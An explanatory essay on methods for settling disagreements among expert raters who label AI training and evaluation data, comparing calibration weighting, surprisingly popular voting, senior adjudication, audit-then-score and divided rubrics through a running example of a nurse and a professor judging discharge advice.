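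Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the advantage lasts beyond the questions used to set the weights, and whether experts have a reason to answer each question honestly. Early re-tests disagreed on whether the advantage lasts, as Colson and Cooke (2017) documented in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. The result from 49 studies is fairly reassuring, but it still relies on Cooke's own score to judge his method, a criticism that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes of earlier tests. An expert could also answer dishonestly by giving 18 very wide ranges and two absurd ones, so that the truth falls outside her range about as often as it should. Her accuracy score would be excellent, and only her precision score would lower her weight.

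Calleo found a further problem with the formula, which assumes that the questions are independent. Analysts choose questions close to the subject, so the answers often share a cause. If all 20 questions came from one ward's records for one winter, a flu outbreak could push every answer up, and a well-calibrated expert would be wrong on many of them for the same reason. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

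The nurse and the professor could use Cooke's method only after turning their preference into a quantity, such as how many of 100 families will make a mistake with the tablets after reading each answer. The calibration questions might ask how many of last year's heart failure patients came back within 30 days, or how many had old tablets at home. Whoever writes these questions can favour the professor by drawing them from published trials, or the nurse by drawing them from the ward's records, although either can still score well on unfamiliar questions by giving suitably wide ranges. The method also can't settle whether a good answer should be complete or short, because no measurement would show that the nurse or the professor was wrong.

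For simple labels, a developer can skip the ranges and weight raters by how often they get known cases right. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, a plain vote among users of a labelling app was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for a single dermatologist. Selecting the best performers and weighting their votes by accuracy added three or four percentage points. If four cardiologists had all learned the same outdated rule, this approach would reveal their error, provided some of the known cases involved that rule. Dawid and Skene's procedure would not, because it estimates accuracy from agreement.

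### Ask raters to predict each other's answers

A developer with no calibration questions can use the method in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017). Each rater gives an answer and predicts how other raters will answer. The developer then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that more people gave than the group predicted.

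Suppose that 100 cardiologists and nurses say which discharge answer will lead to fewer mistakes with the tablets, and 60% say A and 40% say B. Those who say A expect 85% of the group to say A, so they forecast 15% for B. Those who say B know that theirs is the less common opinion. They expect 75% to say A and forecast 25% for B. The average forecast for B is

0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × 25% = 19%.

In fact 40% said B, so B wins although most raters chose A.

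Prelec and colleagues use the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania to explain why this can work. Most people wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others will say yes, while people who say yes seldom suspect that anyone disagrees. In the theory behind the method, raters know roughly how the vote would split if each answer were true, but not which answer is true. Suppose 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. Raters would then predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. Because Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual yes vote is 60%, which is lower than predicted, so the method selects "no".

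The method was tested on 490 questions, including state capitals, the prices of artworks, and whether skin lesions in photographs were benign or malignant, as judged by dermatologists. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was expensive, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The majority did worse because each professional knew that most works are cheap, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter.

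An informed minority can win in this way if it is large enough, expects to be outnumbered, and knows something the majority hasn't considered. But a misinformed minority can produce the same numbers. Suppose the 40% are nurses who all picked up a false belief on one ward, and the cardiologists have never heard of it. The nurses expect to be outnumbered and the cardiologists expect everyone to agree with them, so B wins again, even though it is wrong. The theory excludes this case by assuming raters draw sensible conclusions from their evidence.

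The minority can also lose when it is right, if everybody already knows about the dispute. If those who say A forecast 45% for B and those who say B forecast 50%, the average forecast is 47%. B's actual share of 40% is below that, so A wins. The method therefore favours the group whose opinions the other side hasn't heard. This group will often be the practitioners, since nurses usually know what the guideline says, but the people who wrote it are seldom on the ward when nurses talk at the change of shift.

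When people predict real events, the advantage is small and depends on who takes part. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared it with a majority vote:

| Events and raters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| American football, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| American football, students with the best scores on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
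| US elections, people who called themselves experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| US elections, people who did well on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method beat a majority vote only when the raters knew the subject, and even then by just a few games or elections. Compared with the vote, it did worst among people who merely said they were experts. A developer who wants to use it should therefore test raters' knowledge first.

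Choosing the surprisingly popular answer may have no advantage over majority voting when AI models replace the raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) gives an example in which a majority vote among models is right with probability 7/8 and the surprisingly popular answer is right with probability 3/4.

### Refer the dispute to someone senior

Adjudication often still relies on titles, because someone has to choose the senior person who decides. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful version from Forum AI, which builds automatic judges of AI answers. Senior experts look at the same AI outputs and explain their verdicts in long interviews. A small internal group turns the explanations into written standards, and other experts apply those standards without seeing one another's labels.

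If two of these experts disagree, a senior expert chooses the label. If people keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team rewrites it. Some disputes persist because well-informed people differ at a deep level, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". Those go to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree. The system therefore records a single answer even when both sides may be reasonable. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this hides real ambiguity, and they plan to record it in future.

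Goldfarb and colleagues tried the system on AI answers about the news. Two experts who had not written the standards agreed well on what type of source an answer cited (alpha 0.83) and whether the answer was neutral (0.72), and somewhat less on which way a biased answer leaned (0.65). An AI judge built from the standards identified the sources that experts considered bad much more reliably than AI agents that had written their own rubrics (kappa 0.79, against 0.30 and 0.03), partly because nobody had told the agents which sources the experts considered bad. The figures show that people and models can apply the standards consistently, but Goldfarb and colleagues say it is an open question whether an equally qualified panel would have produced different labels.

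Forum AI itself picks the experts. Candidates work through practice cases, and the organisation judges how carefully they reason, not whether they reach its answers. It also tries to include different professions and political outlooks. This is better than going by rank, but its senior experts include former intelligence directors, hospital leaders and executives of large financial institutions. Goldfarb and colleagues accurately call them practitioners, but a hospital leader's practice is running a hospital. A similar panel for the discharge case might include a medical director and a chief nurse but nobody who had sent a patient home that week. If the panel decided that good advice is complete, it would have settled the disagreement against the ward nurse before she labelled anything.

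Whoever settles a disagreement should at least record the reasons for the decision. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six language models labelled remarks from tutoring sessions using an early draft of the labelling rules. Experts then labelled cases on which the models had disagreed and explained their choices, and another model turned the explanations into new rules. Models using those rules matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they used rules that the experts had revised in weekly meetings over six months.

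### Keep the answer key open to challenge

A developer can let anyone with better evidence reopen a label instead of choosing a final judge. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* for claims in long research reports written by AI. PhD-level specialists, each with at least one published paper in the field, first labelled the claims as supported or unsupported. Among the claims, the researchers had hidden 143 with known answers, including 120 in which they had planted an error. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Calling every hidden claim unsupported would have scored 84%, so the specialists must have missed many of the planted errors.

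Huang and colleagues call their remedy "audit-then-score". An AI system labels the same claims and must submit evidence wherever it disagrees with the answer key. An expert compares that evidence with the reasons already on file and decides whether to change the key. The system gets its score only after this review. After three rounds with increasingly strong AI systems, the key was right on 90.9% of the hidden claims. The three rounds took about a third of the experts' total time.

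In the first round, the AI system was right on about 73% of the hidden claims and the experts on 61%, but after the audit the key was right on 80%. The experts changed their minds four times out of five when only the system was right, and it misled them about one time in six when only they were right. When both were wrong, no expert found the mistake on a second look, which suggests that the gain in accuracy came from the new evidence and not just from the extra time.

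The process could still drift towards whatever answers the challengers favour. Huang and colleagues used their own system as the challenger in the last two rounds, and a version of it then scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, against 69.1% for the best rival. It may well be the best system, but its challenges had helped shape the answer key. The team plans to have experts recheck the key whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of it.

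A nurse could in principle challenge a professor's label in this way and win, but audit-then-score favours whoever can cite something, because the experts and the AI systems check claims against published literature. The nurse would need a study showing that families mix up old and new tablets, or at least records from her ward, and if nobody has written down what she knows, the professor's label stands.

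### Divide the rubric

When the professor and the nurse know about different parts of the answer, a developer can split the rubric into narrow criteria, use calibration questions to find out which group is more accurate on each, and let that group judge it. The professor might check the doses and the weight gain at which a patient should call the ward. The nurse might judge whether a man living alone could follow the instructions, and a few patients' relatives could show what they remembered the next day.

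There is little direct evidence that letting people choose their own subjects improves labels. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* reports a similar approach, in which experts were generally free to choose the regions and hazards on which they gave estimates, but the study did not compare this with having everybody answer everything. The approach also relies on people knowing what they are good at, and the self-described election experts suggest that they may not.

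The separate judgements still have to be combined into one label. Suppose the professor rates medical content at 9 out of 10 for answer A and 6 for answer B, while the nurse rates usability at 4 for A and 9 for B. If medical content has weight w and usability has weight 1 − w, A scores 4 + 5w and B scores 9 − 3w, so A wins if w is above 0.625. The result therefore depends on whoever sets the weight, even if both raters are right about their own criteria.

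Replacing the weights with a vote can cause a different problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) warns that reasonable ways of combining judgements can produce inconsistent results. For example, three raters might agree that an answer should pass only if it is both correct and usable:

| Rater | Correct? | Usable? | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
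| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most raters think the answer is correct and most think it is usable, so it passes if the developer counts votes on each criterion but fails if the developer counts votes on the final verdict. The developer has to choose between these procedures before seeing the labels, because otherwise they can pick the winner by choosing the procedure.

Dividing the rubric favours practitioners more than most methods do, because nobody can overrule them on the criteria they judge. But those criteria have to be in the rubric. If the people who wrote the guideline also write the rubric and leave out usability, the nurse has nothing to judge.

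### Keep both answers and say when each applies

Two raters who choose different answers may be imagining different patients. The professor may be thinking of a man whose daughter visits every day and sorts his tablets into a box, and the nurse of a man who can't read his scales. The developer can ask each of them when the other answer would be better. If the professor says she would choose B for someone who struggles with written instructions, and the nurse says she would choose A for a patient whose family already manages his medicines well, they don't disagree much. The developer could then write the label as "A if someone else manages the tablets, otherwise B". A chatbot trained on it would have to ask the daughter about the tablets before it answered.

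For their standards on neutral news answers, Goldfarb and colleagues' experts settled on a flowchart that first sorts the user's request by type and then applies the rule for that type. An answer that argues for one side fails if the user asked an open question, but not if the user asked for the case for that side. A single rule for both would have made careful raters disagree. Stating what the right answer depends on might also settle some of the HealthBench physicians' disputes over conversations that lacked context.

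A claim that the right answer depends on conditions needs testing like any other. Testing whether B is better for patients who manage their own tablets and A is better for the rest would take about four times as many patients as detecting an equally large difference between A and B overall. Without such a test, a conditional label may only be a polite way to avoid saying that someone is wrong. If the professor's answer gives a dangerous dose, it is dangerous for every family and should be removed from the data, whatever condition is attached to it.

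This method favours neither group as long as a chatbot can find out the conditions. The professor's conditions, such as the patient's kidney function or the other drugs he takes, are often in his record. The nurse may be going by how the daughter looked when someone explained the tablets to her, which a chatbot that reads only typed messages can't see. But it could ask the daughter to write, in her own words, what she is going to do with the old tablets.
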